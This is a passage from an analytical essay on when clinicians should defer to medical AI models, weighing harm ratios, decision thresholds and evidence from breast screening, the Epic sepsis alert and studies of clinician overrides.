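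Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens consider a less one-sided case in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2020). A clinician is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, and a model gives a similar probability to another. Some philosophers hold that she should become less confident when an equally competent judge disagrees, and others hold that she may keep her view. Grote and Berens find no way to settle the matter if she and the model are equally competent. But developers probably trained and tested the model on the judgments of several experts, which makes deferring to it look reasonable, especially for a novice. Deferring also gives her a defence if the diagnosis is wrong, though it doesn't protect the patient from the error.

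Grote and Berens argue that a clinician can't properly assess a model when she can't see how it reached its answer and when such models tend to be overconfident. They don't conclude that clinicians should generally defer. A good track record resolves much of this concern. As Grote and Berens point out, doctors often prescribe a drug without knowing why it works. A trial can show that it does. But a clinician can't learn from a lower overall error rate how much to trust the model when it is 80% confident in a particular diagnosis. For that, somebody must have checked that the model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

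### Averages and the single patient

Medical studies could confirm or refute each of the first three premises, but not premise 4, because it is about how to choose. A common objection is that a doctor treats one patient at a time, and that averages over thousands of people give no information about any one of them.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl used Russian roulette to answer the objection that averages tell us nothing about single events. In their example, somebody has to play once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The choice clearly matters, even though the player will pull the trigger only once and will either live or die.

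The clinician's own judgment, like the model's, depends on earlier patients. When she thinks that a rash looks like measles, she is comparing it with rashes that she or her teachers have seen. If earlier cases were no guide to this patient, she could not rely on her own experience or on the model.

But the player knows only how many bullets each gun holds, whereas a clinician usually knows more about her patient. If the patient is over eighty and the model does worse than clinicians in that age group, the clinician should use the figures for that group, because choosing the least expected harm means using this kind of information. So premise 1 has to hold for the narrowest group that includes the patient and for which there is good evidence. Something about the patient that no study has measured could still be a reason to doubt the model. Premise 2 concerns whether clinicians can recognise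 such things reliably.

The policy with the least total harm usually doesn't sacrifice one patient for others, though a clinician might object that it could, and that she owes her loyalty to her own patient. If nothing distinguishes that patient from the rest of the group, the policy that harms the fewest people in the group also gives the patient the lowest risk of harm.

The conflict is real when the benefits go to somebody else. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) argues that it can be permissible to rely on a model that is slightly less accurate than the best clinician reasonably available. The model may be so much cheaper that the savings do more good elsewhere, or it may be fast enough to catch a deadly disease earlier. Premise 4 also supports this, because it is about harm, not accuracy.

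Mainz and colleagues also describe a case where this reasoning looks unfair. A hospital adopts a cheap model that misses slightly more stomach cancers, and spends the savings on helping a much larger number of people recover a little better from broken ankles. Adding up the harms could favour the hospital's choice. Many philosophers would reject it because they don't think small benefits to many people can justify a grave harm to a few. Mainz and colleagues don't take a side, but point out that their argument still applies when a hospital accepts less accuracy for a milder disease to treat a more severe one better.

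Premise 4 is therefore safest when a policy reduces the same kind of harm for the same group of patients. It is easier to dispute when following a model would mean a few more missed cancers but spare thousands of healthy people a biopsy. Whether that policy does less harm depends on the harm ratio.

### Whether harm from following a machine is worse

Emanuel concedes that people forgive a death caused by a human somewhat more readily than one caused by a machine. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, appeals to a similar feeling in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. If harm from following a machine is morally worse than harm from following a doctor, it is a mistake to count the two equally.

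Someone might want clinicians to be free to override the model because they think a death from following it is worse than a death from a clinician's own judgment. Suppose that 50 patients in some group would die if clinicians always followed the model, and 70 if clinicians could override it. To prefer overrides for this reason, they must think a death from following the model is at least 1.4 times as bad, even if all 70 deaths came from clinicians' own judgment. I find that hard to defend to the 20 additional patients, for whom death would be equally bad either way. Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare keeping physicians in the loop with letting people keep driving cars that have automatic safety features. By their figures, such cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's self-driving cars would.

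The common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it doesn't reliably support the difference, because it can favour following the model in one case and overriding it in another. A clinician who follows a false alarm may order a needless biopsy, while one who follows a mistaken all-clear does nothing and leaves a tumour to grow. Overriding the model can lead to the same harms, since she may order a needless biopsy after rejecting a correct all-clear or leave a tumour to grow after rejecting a correct alarm.

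Some machine errors seem especially hard to excuse. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of whom had used AI tools. Some worried that AI could make errors that would be unusual for an expert, and one GP said that it "can't put the lesion into the context of the patient". If a clinician defers to such an error, the patient can make the serious complaint that any competent dermatologist would have recognised her melanoma. But a patient whose clinician wrongly overrode the model can complain that the right answer was on the screen, and it isn't clear why the first patient has been wronged more.

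Public anger at machine errors could still matter because of its effects. If women stopped attending breast screening because a program made the decisions, some of their cancers would go unnoticed. Under Premise 4, a hospital must count those cancers, and there could be enough of them to make a more accurate model the worse choice. How many people would stay away is a factual question, and the answer could change as patients get used to the technology.

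### One model repeating the same mistake

A single model may also make the same mistake in thousands of patients, while doctors make different ones. Suppose that a health service treats 100,000 patients and that its doctors misjudge 5% of them. Because their errors have different causes, the total stays close to 5,000. The service is considering a model that has a 90% chance of working as it did in testing, with an error rate of 3%, and a 10% chance of having a hidden fault that raises the rate to 13%. The model's expected number of errors is lower, at 4,000, but it has a 10% chance of making 13,000.

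Premise 4 implies that the service should use the model, which would lower each patient's risk from 5% to 4%. A disaster of 13,000 errors might do damage that the count leaves out, for instance by overwhelming the clinics that have to correct the errors. But with these numbers, that extra damage would have to be as bad as another 10,000 errors to cancel the model's advantage. Disliking large disasters isn't enough by itself to reject premise 4.

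Comparing one doctor with one model can make the model look safer than it would be if it replaced every doctor a patient might see, because a second doctor can catch what the first one missed. Suppose a doctor misses a certain illness in 20% of the patients who have it, and the model misses it in only 10%. Two doctors whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss it in only 4% of these patients. Asking the same model again about the same facts would probably produce the same mistake, so it would still miss the illness in about 10%. Two doctors would therefore miss the illness less often than the better model, though they would also raise more false alarms.

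Doctors' errors are related, however, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and pick up the same habits. Emanuel and Baker-Butler mention drugs that the American Geriatrics Society lists as inappropriate for older people. Studies have found that doctors prescribe them to between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions. Suppose half the patients each doctor misses in the invented example have an illness so unusual that every doctor would miss it. Two doctors would then miss about 11% between them, slightly more than the model alone. The protection patients get from variety among doctors therefore depends heavily on how often doctors make the same mistakes, which a study can't show if it reports only average error rates.

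A fault that affects every patient can also be easier to repair. Kelly and colleagues took only about two weeks to notice that Google's breast screening model would recall too many women and change its threshold. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors would take much longer. But excess recalls are visible within days, whereas a model that misses a rare cancer may do so for years before anyone notices.

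The worry about repeated errors is therefore a good reason to keep some independent checks, perhaps by a clinician who reads a sample of cases before seeing the model's output. A second model might help too, if it doesn't make the same errors as the first. Power cuts and cyberattacks could also disable a model everywhere in a hospital at once, so Emanuel accepts that hospitals will still need skilled doctors who can care for patients without AI. Those doctors would have to keep practising the tasks that the model normally does, even if it does them better.

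## Weighing missed illness against false alarms

The argument for deferring to the model depends on it doing less harm than clinicians, but most studies only count errors. A model can make about half as many errors as a clinician and still do more harm if more of its errors are missed illnesses.

Suppose two models assess the same 10,000 hypothetical patients as the clinician, 500 of whom are ill. Model A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%, while Model B has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96%.

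| | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Harm if k = 5 | Harm if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 100 | 950 | 1,050 | 1,450 | 2,950 |
| Model A | 50 | 760 | 810 | 1,010 | 1,760 |
| Model B | 150 | 380 | 530 | 1,130 | 3,380 |

Here k is the harm ratio. The last two columns show the number of false alarms plus k times the number of misses, so their unit is the harm of one false alarm.

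Model A makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it does less harm than the clinician whatever the harm ratio is. Model B spares 570 healthy patients a false alarm but misses 50 more ill ones. It does less harm than the clinician only if

150k + 380 < 100k + 950,

which simplifies to 50k < 570, or k < 11.4. If the illness is a mild infection and patients will come back next week if they get worse, k could easily be below 11.4. If it is a cancer that may be incurable by the time anyone finds it, k could be far higher. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise in both cases that Model B makes half as many errors as doctors.

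The same method shows that B does less harm than A only if the harm ratio, k, is below 3.8. A hospital that sets k at 8 should therefore prefer A to B, and B to its clinician.

### When a risk is high enough to act on

The harm ratio also determines how likely an illness must be before a doctor should treat it. Suppose the probability that a patient is ill is p. If the doctor treats, there is a probability of 1 − p that the treatment is needless, so the expected harm is 1 − p. If she doesn't treat, there is a probability p that she has left an illness untreated, and the expected harm is pk. Treating does less harm when pk > 1 − p, which means when

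p > 1/(1 + k).

If missing an illness is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat any patient whose risk of having it is above 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%.

This reasoning long predates AI models in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can also order a test. Below the lower threshold she should do nothing, above the higher one she should treat without testing, and between them she should test first.

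The harm of missing an illness depends on how much treatment would have helped. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth taking only if a person's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. A better drug can therefore lower the right threshold for a model, even if the model stays the same.

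Counting all errors equally means setting k at 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. Anyone who ranks models by their total errors is therefore assuming that doctors should leave an illness untreated until it is more likely than not, which few doctors would accept for cancer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. A common recommendation is to do the more extensive operation when the risk is at least 10%. But when clinicians from different countries discussed the threshold, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%, which correspond to harm ratios of 19 and 1.5. In the invented group, Model B would be the worst of the three models at a harm ratio of 19 and the best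 at 1.5.

Models A and B could be the same program with two different thresholds. Moving from B's threshold to A's would flag 480 more patients, of whom 100 (20.8%) are ill. That share equals 1/(1 + k) when k is 3.8, the value at which A and B do equal harm.

Vickers and colleagues compare models in this way by calculating their net benefit. They divide a model's false alarms by the harm ratio and subtract the result from the number of ill patients it finds. At a ratio of 9, Model A is as useful as a test that found 366 ill patients and raised no false alarms. The equivalent figures are 308 for Model B and 294 for the clinician.

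All this assumes that the predicted risks are right. Vickers and colleagues point out that if somebody divided every prediction by ten, the model would still rank patients correctly. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial compared both kinds of error in real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. The AI program determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial tested radiologists and AI working together.

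In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,110 women for further tests and found cancer in 338, so 772 were false alarms. In the standard group, they recalled 1,027 and found cancer in 262, so 765 were false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which include interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, based on subtracting the cancers found at screening from the totals of 420 and 355 given by the medical news site ecancer.

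The AI group therefore had 11 fewer misses and 7 more false alarms, in groups of almost equal size. On these counts, AI support did less harm if a missed cancer is more than about two-thirds as bad as a needless recall, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, and they narrowly succeeded. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

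Some of that higher sensitivity may come from overdiagnosis, which means finding real cancers that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with tumours, so the standard group probably had about 65 more cancers still undetected. These may all surface later, in which case finding them early could save lives, or some may be overdiagnosed. An overdiagnosed cancer still counts as a success in the sensitivity figure, but the woman may have surgery and years of worry for nothing.

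An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is optimistic about the additional cancers because most were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a tumour that was never going to spread would also be small and confined to the breast. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because if the AI group's extra tumours were merely found sooner, radiologists should find fewer in those women next time.

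If all 65 were overdiagnosed, which is unlikely, AI support would mean 11 fewer missed cancers but 65 women treated needlessly for cancer. It would then do less harm only if a missed cancer were at least about six times as bad as needless treatment. Some people would still say that it is, but this would no longer be obvious.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to severe infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A high harm ratio therefore seems right. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

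University of Michigan researchers then tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and the alert was false in 6,128 of those. Software that never raised an alert would have missed every case of sepsis but made about a third as many errors in total.

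Even the correct alerts were often no help, because clinicians had already recognised the illness. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. Epic had reported much better performance. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition he thought too imprecise to matter to patients.

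These figures describe the first version of the model. Epic released a second in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, with thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. At its published rates, the new version would have missed about 540 of the 1,345 cases at Michigan and raised roughly 5,300 false alarms.

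The new version is clearly better, but most of its alarms are still false. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

A nurse who has seen many false alarms about sepsis may stop responding to the correct ones, even if each false alarm may take only a few minutes to deal with. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 scores above the threshold for each case of sepsis that followed within 12 hours. Software can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

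The harm formula leaves this effect out because it treats each false alarm as equally bad, however many there are. Model A raises 1,210 alarms, of which 450 are correct. If tired staff ignored one in five alarms at random and did nothing else for those patients, 90 more ill patients would go untreated. Misses would rise from 50 to 140, more than the clinician makes alone. A hospital with overworked staff might therefore do better with a higher threshold, even if it considers a missed case of sepsis catastrophic.

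### Who chooses the threshold

Someone has to decide how bad it is to miss an illness before a model can classify patients as "ill" or "not ill". This is a value judgment that data about accuracy can't settle, and the people who make it often don't present it as one.

When a product comes with a fixed threshold, the developer has decided how to weigh missed illness against false alarms. But a developer doesn't know how many staff a hospital has, and the same threshold can have different effects in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the new Epic model's threshold at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Using a single score for both would have meant many more missed cases at one or many more false alarms at the other.

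A hospital can adjust the threshold to its own patients and staff. It has a reasonable claim to do so when false alarms use up scans or beds that other patients need. But hospitals and insurers also have financial interests, and insurers may save money when a model recommends less treatment.

Professional bodies set thresholds through guidelines. An American oncology guideline recommends considering preventive drugs for women whose risk of invasive breast cancer in the next five years is above 1.66%. By the formula, this implies that failing to treat a woman who will get cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating one who won't. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, criticise using one threshold for everybody, because the best threshold can differ between patients. They also show that a threshold that would be best for correct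 risk estimates may lead to poor decisions if the model's estimates are wrong.

Doctors differ as well, and one who fears a lawsuit over a missed cancer may order tests at a lower risk than her patient would choose. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. He might think two years of daily growth hormone injections are worth even a chance of two more centimetres. His doctor might not, because of the rare side effects, and the insurer and the drug's manufacturer have their own reasons for disagreeing. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 argued the case from the perspective of the doctor, the insurer or the parents, depending on its instructions.

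Language models make the value judgment harder to find, because they can recommend a treatment without stating any threshold. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models one cancer case and one heart case and had them rate from 1 to 5 how aggressive their own advice was. When the patient expressed no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. A hospital that switched models might therefore change how aggressively it treats patients without anyone deciding to.

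When Basu added a statement of what the patient wanted, every model's response acknowledged it, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. This evidence is weak because it comes from two cases and relies on the models' own ratings, and newer models have since replaced the ones Basu tested.

Telling a model the harm ratio may not work either. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman had a high or low risk of diabetes. They told the models how many times worse a miss was than a false alarm, or the reverse, using three different wordings. The answers shifted consistently in the right direction in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. The models were small or old by current standards, so newer ones may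 do better, but a hospital would need to test its model before relying on this method.

The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes one proposed remedy, a plan by Isaac Kohane of Harvard and colleagues for labels that would show an AI tool's priorities, such as saving money or treating aggressively. Labels would help a hospital choose between products, but they wouldn't help a patient whose priorities differ from those of the product the hospital chose.

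### When a patient may reject a correct prediction

Suppose that two men each have a 15% risk of aggressive prostate cancer, and nobody disputes the figure. The first has young children and thinks a missed cancer would be 9 times as bad as a needless biopsy. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile for him at any risk above 10%, so he should have one. The second is older and dreads invasive procedures. He would accept a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more, which implies that he thinks a missed cancer would be 4 times as bad as a needless biopsy, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) explains. He should decline the biopsy and have regular check-ups instead.

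If 100 men like the second all had a biopsy, 85 of the biopsies would be needless. If they all declined, 15 cancers would go undetected for now, which by his harm ratio is as bad as 60 needless biopsies. So he is right to decline, even though he fully accepts the prediction. His decision would still be right if he turned out to be one of the 15, although a study of the model's accuracy would count it as a miss.

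If the hospital required the second man's doctor to follow a "biopsy" verdict based on a 10% threshold, it would be imposing the first man's values on the second. The premise that one should choose the policy with the least expected harm doesn't support this if harm is measured by how bad each outcome would be for the patient himself.

*Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a recent prostate cancer study, reports that raising a model's biopsy threshold from a 25% risk to 30% avoided another 21 biopsies in about 260 men but missed 6 more significant cancers. The other 15 men avoided a needless biopsy, so the higher threshold is better only for somebody who thinks a missed cancer is less than 2.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The researchers suggest that a higher threshold may suit men who particularly want to avoid a biopsy or who have other serious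 illnesses. Vickers and colleagues, writing about a hypothetical group of men, thought it unreasonable for anyone to insist on a risk above 20% before having a biopsy. Specialists evidently can't settle the choice of threshold by expertise alone.

Patients' stated values can be unreliable. Yu and colleagues describe several ways of measuring them, including the standard gamble, in which a patient chooses between living in poor health for certain and a gamble that brings either normal health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the patient has no preference. Somebody who would accept at most a 1% risk of death to avoid one outcome, and at most 0.1% to avoid another, thinks the first is ten times as bad. But answers can change with the wording of the question, and few clinics have time to ask. Some patients will also have no settled view, so doctors need a sensible default for them.

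These difficulties are a reason to explain the choice carefully, and perhaps to ask twice, but a poor reason to use a developer's harm ratio when the patient has a clear one of her own. However, she can't justify ignoring a 15% risk by saying that she feels fine. She would then be disputing the risk estimate itself, and her values don't make her more likely to be right about facts.

A hospital can't always ask a patient with sepsis which error she would rather risk, because she may be confused or unconscious and the alert's threshold has to be set before she arrives. Her family may know that she would refuse intensive care. That is a reason to change what doctors do after the alert, but she still benefits if they know she has sepsis.

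## Why average superiority does not settle each disagreement

If a hospital had to leave every decision about the invented group of 10,000 patients to either the clinician or Model A, it should choose the model, which makes fewer errors of both kinds. But a hospital can settle some disagreements in the model's favour and others in the clinician's. To do that well, it has to know who tends to be right in which disagreements, and average error rates don't show this.

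### Who is right when they disagree

Who has the final say matters only when the clinician and the model disagree. The table below uses the same error rates for each and adds an assumption about how often both are wrong about the same patient.

| | Both right | Only the model right | Only the clinician right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | 370 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 500 |
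| Patient is not ill | 8,040 | 700 | 510 | 250 | 9,500 |
| Total | 8,410 | 780 | 540 | 270 | 10,000 |

The model and the doctors disagree about 1,320 patients, and the model is right about 780 of them, or 59%. Someone who knew only that they disagreed should side with the model, but would be wrong 41% of the time.

The same error rates could produce a different number of disagreements. The model makes 240 fewer errors than the clinician, so it must be right in 240 more disagreements than she is, but the total can vary. Suppose the model found every ill patient the clinician found, and raised false alarms only where she did too. They would then disagree in only 240 cases, the model would be right in all of them, and she could never improve on its answer by overriding it. In the table above, overriding the model would correct its answer in 540 cases.

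A clinician who disagrees with the model also knows which of them flagged illness. When only the model flags illness, 80 of 590 patients are ill (14%), so the clinician is right 86% of the time. When only the clinician flags illness, 30 of 730 are ill (4%), so the model is right 96% of the time. The "not ill" judgment is usually right in both cases because few people in this group are ill.

Being usually right isn't enough if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. By the threshold formula, an alarm is worth acting on if alarms of its kind include fewer than k false alarms per ill patient found, where k is the harm ratio, or how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When only the model flags illness, there are 510 false alarms and 80 ill patients, or about 6.4 false alarms per ill patient. When only the clinician does, there are 700 and 30, or about 23.3. Always following the model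 is the best fixed rule only if the harm ratio is between 6.4 and 23.3. Below that range, the hospital should act only when both flag illness, and above it, when either does.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Harm if k = 5 | Harm if k = 20 | Harm if k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act only when both flag illness | 130 | 250 | 900 | 2,850 | 4,150 |
| Always follow the model | 50 | 760 | 1,010 | 1,760 | 2,260 |
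| Always follow the clinician | 100 | 950 | 1,450 | 2,950 | 3,950 |
| Act when either flags illness | 20 | 1,460 | 1,560 | 1,860 | 2,060 |

Always following the clinician is never the best rule, because it means acting when only she raises an alarm and not when only the model does, even though the model's lone alarms are more reliable. But her opinion is useful at both ends of the range. At a harm ratio of 30, her suspicion justifies investigating a patient the model has cleared, and at a ratio of 5, her reassurance justifies ignoring the model's alarm.

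### Lone alarms in breast screening

A second reader can be worth having even if it is no better than the first. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists and an AI program assessed 15,356 screening examinations. The radiologists found 105 cancers between them and the program found 102. These included 92 cancers found by both, 13 found only by the radiologists, and 10 found only by the program.

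Acting on the program's alarms as well as the radiologists' raised the number of women recalled from 689 to 838. The 149 additional recalls led to 10 cancers and 139 false alarms, or about 14 false alarms for each cancer. On these figures, a screening service should add the program if it thinks a missed cancer is more than about 14 times as bad as a needless recall. The service would also need staff for 861 more case discussions, which this comparison leaves out. The figures can't include cancers that neither the radiologists nor the program found.

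The German programme provides evidence about disagreements in both directions. When radiologists accepted the AI's alerts, they recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers, or fewer than two false alarms for each cancer. They also recalled 1,905 women whose images the AI had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, or 94 false alarms for each. Eisemann and colleagues also ran the AI on the images of women whose radiologists hadn't used it. Those radiologists recalled 1,162 women whose images it tagged as normal and found 25 cancers, or about 45 false alarms for each. The last two ratios are imprecise because they are based on so few cancers.

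These figures make the program look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the alerts that radiologists rejected and the images about which it was less confident. Even so, they suggest that a radiologist's lone suspicion about an image tagged as normal is worth pursuing only if a missed cancer is at least several dozen times as bad as a needless recall, as some women would say it is.

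### The broken leg

The rules so far treat all disagreements of the same kind alike. A clinician might do better by generally following the model but overriding it in cases she selects. Suppose she overrides Model A for 100 patients and is right in 70 of those cases. She removes 70 errors and adds 30, so the total falls from 810 to 770. If she instead overrides it for 600 patients and does no better than if she had picked disagreements at random, she is right in 41% of those cases. She removes 246 errors and adds 354, so the total rises to 918.

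Meehl's 1954 book describes a clear case for overruling a formula. A sociologist's formula gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to the formula. Researchers may leave such facts out of a formula because each one is rare, but there are many different rare facts, and together they could affect a good number of patients.

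Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, warn against applying the hip-cast example too broadly. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that people in hip casts don't go out to the cinema. In most clinical exceptions, the fact, its implication, or both are less certain. A doctor who blames a man's chest pain on stress because the man has just lost his job could be wrong that he is stressed, that stress explains the pain, or both.

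The argument for the warning is arithmetic. If clinicians were right in more than half of the cases where they disagreed with a formula, they would make fewer errors than the formula overall. Studies show that they don't, so they must usually be wrong when they disagree with it.

But Grove and Meehl see a gap in this argument. Many disagreements arise only because the clinician weighs the same facts less consistently than the formula, not because she is making a deliberate exception. The disagreements could still include a few excellent exceptions. Suppose that 100 of the 1,320 disagreements with Model A involve a true broken leg, and that the clinician is right about 90 of those. She could be right in only 37% of the others and still make 1,050 errors in total, as before. If she kept those 100 exceptions and otherwise followed the model, she would make only 730 errors. If she followed the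 model in those 100 cases and her own judgment in the rest, she would make 1,130. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest teaching clinicians to override a formula only when they have a very clear reason.

Their arithmetic also counts all errors equally. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, overriding the model's all-clear reduces harm when more than one in 21 of the patients affected is ill. Suppose the clinician picks out 200 patients whom only she would flag, and 20 of them are ill. She is wrong nine times out of ten, but she prevents 20 misses and causes 180 false alarms, which reduces the total harm by the equivalent of 220 false alarms. So the fact that most overrides of an all-clear are wrong isn't enough reason to forbid them. Overriding an alarm has a much stricter standard, because she has to be right more than 20 times out of 21 to reduce harm.

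### What the doctor knows and the model does not

Case knowledge is what the clinician knows about a particular patient that the model was not given. For instance, doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to judge how dangerous a patient's bleeding from the stomach or bowel is. The score counts factors such as blood pressure and liver disease but not blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. The patient's records may not mention the drug either if he has rarely seen a doctor, but an emergency physician can ask him about it.

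Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tested whether doctors use such knowledge. They studied 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with this kind of bleeding. A patient counted as needing admission if he had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days.

On average the score did better than the doctors. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, with a sensitivity of 98% against the doctors' 99%.

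Alur and colleagues tested whether the doctors knew anything that the score left out by pairing patients who were identical on all nine facts it uses. Any formula that uses only those facts must give both patients in a pair the same result. The researchers then worked out how swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would change the number of errors. If a doctor had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only the admitted patient turned out to need admission, the swap would turn two correct decisions into a missed case and an unnecessary admission. If doctors had no useful knowledge beyond the nine facts, swaps should reduce errors about as often as they increase them.

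In 1,000 identical pairs, swapping would have increased errors in 42 and reduced them in 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The finding doesn't depend on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, because each harmful swap adds one of each. So although the doctors were less accurate overall than a simple score, they knew useful things that the score didn't take into account.

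Some admissions may look correct only because the patient was in hospital when a specialist decided to operate, since patients who go home can't have an urgent procedure unless they come back. Alur and colleagues counted patients who returned, and they think this problem is limited because different doctors decide about admission and about procedures. The result also applies only to models restricted to those nine facts. A language model given the medication list and the nurse's notes might have much of the information these doctors had, but only if somebody had written it down.

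The test shows that doctors have useful knowledge, but it doesn't show that using this knowledge for every patient would reduce errors much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven risk groups so that simple formulas couldn't distinguish between patients in the same group. Doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups, but adding those decisions to the predictions didn't significantly reduce the average error.

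The doctors' judgment helped most in one of the seven groups. Alur and colleagues tried leaving only that group to the doctors and automating the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who didn't need admission, the share admitted fell from 77% to 54%, while sensitivity fell from 99.7% to 97.4%. For every 1,000 patients, that is about 10 more misses and 136 fewer needless admissions, so the rule does less harm only if a miss is less than about 14 times as harmful as a needless admission. They caution that the rule may be unsuitable for real use, because guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%.

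Knowing a case can also help people avoid acting on software errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child welfare workers whose software sometimes showed the wrong risk score because it had miscalculated a family's history. The workers had access to the correct history and followed the software's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though they hadn't detected the fault. A doctor who knows that a blood sample came from another patient is in a similar position.

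Sometimes a model's accuracy depends on the clinician's own knowledge. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test, and the order appears in the records that the model uses. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an analysis of the first Epic sepsis model. The analysis used only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, the model ranked the first as higher risk 62% of the time. When the researchers left out predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment, this fell to 47%, slightly worse than chance.

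Yang and colleagues warn that leaving out those predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the fall doesn't directly measure how much the model's accuracy depended on clinicians. A similar restriction made little difference to Epic's updated version. But the early result shows why average accuracy can mislead in a disagreement. A doctor who suspects nothing hasn't ordered the test, so the model lacks information that may account for much of its average accuracy.

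The philosophers Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that doctors shouldn't treat a model as an authority at all, because it finds correlations while medicine looks for causes. A doctor has to decide which treatment is right for a particular patient, and that depends partly on the patient's situation and values.

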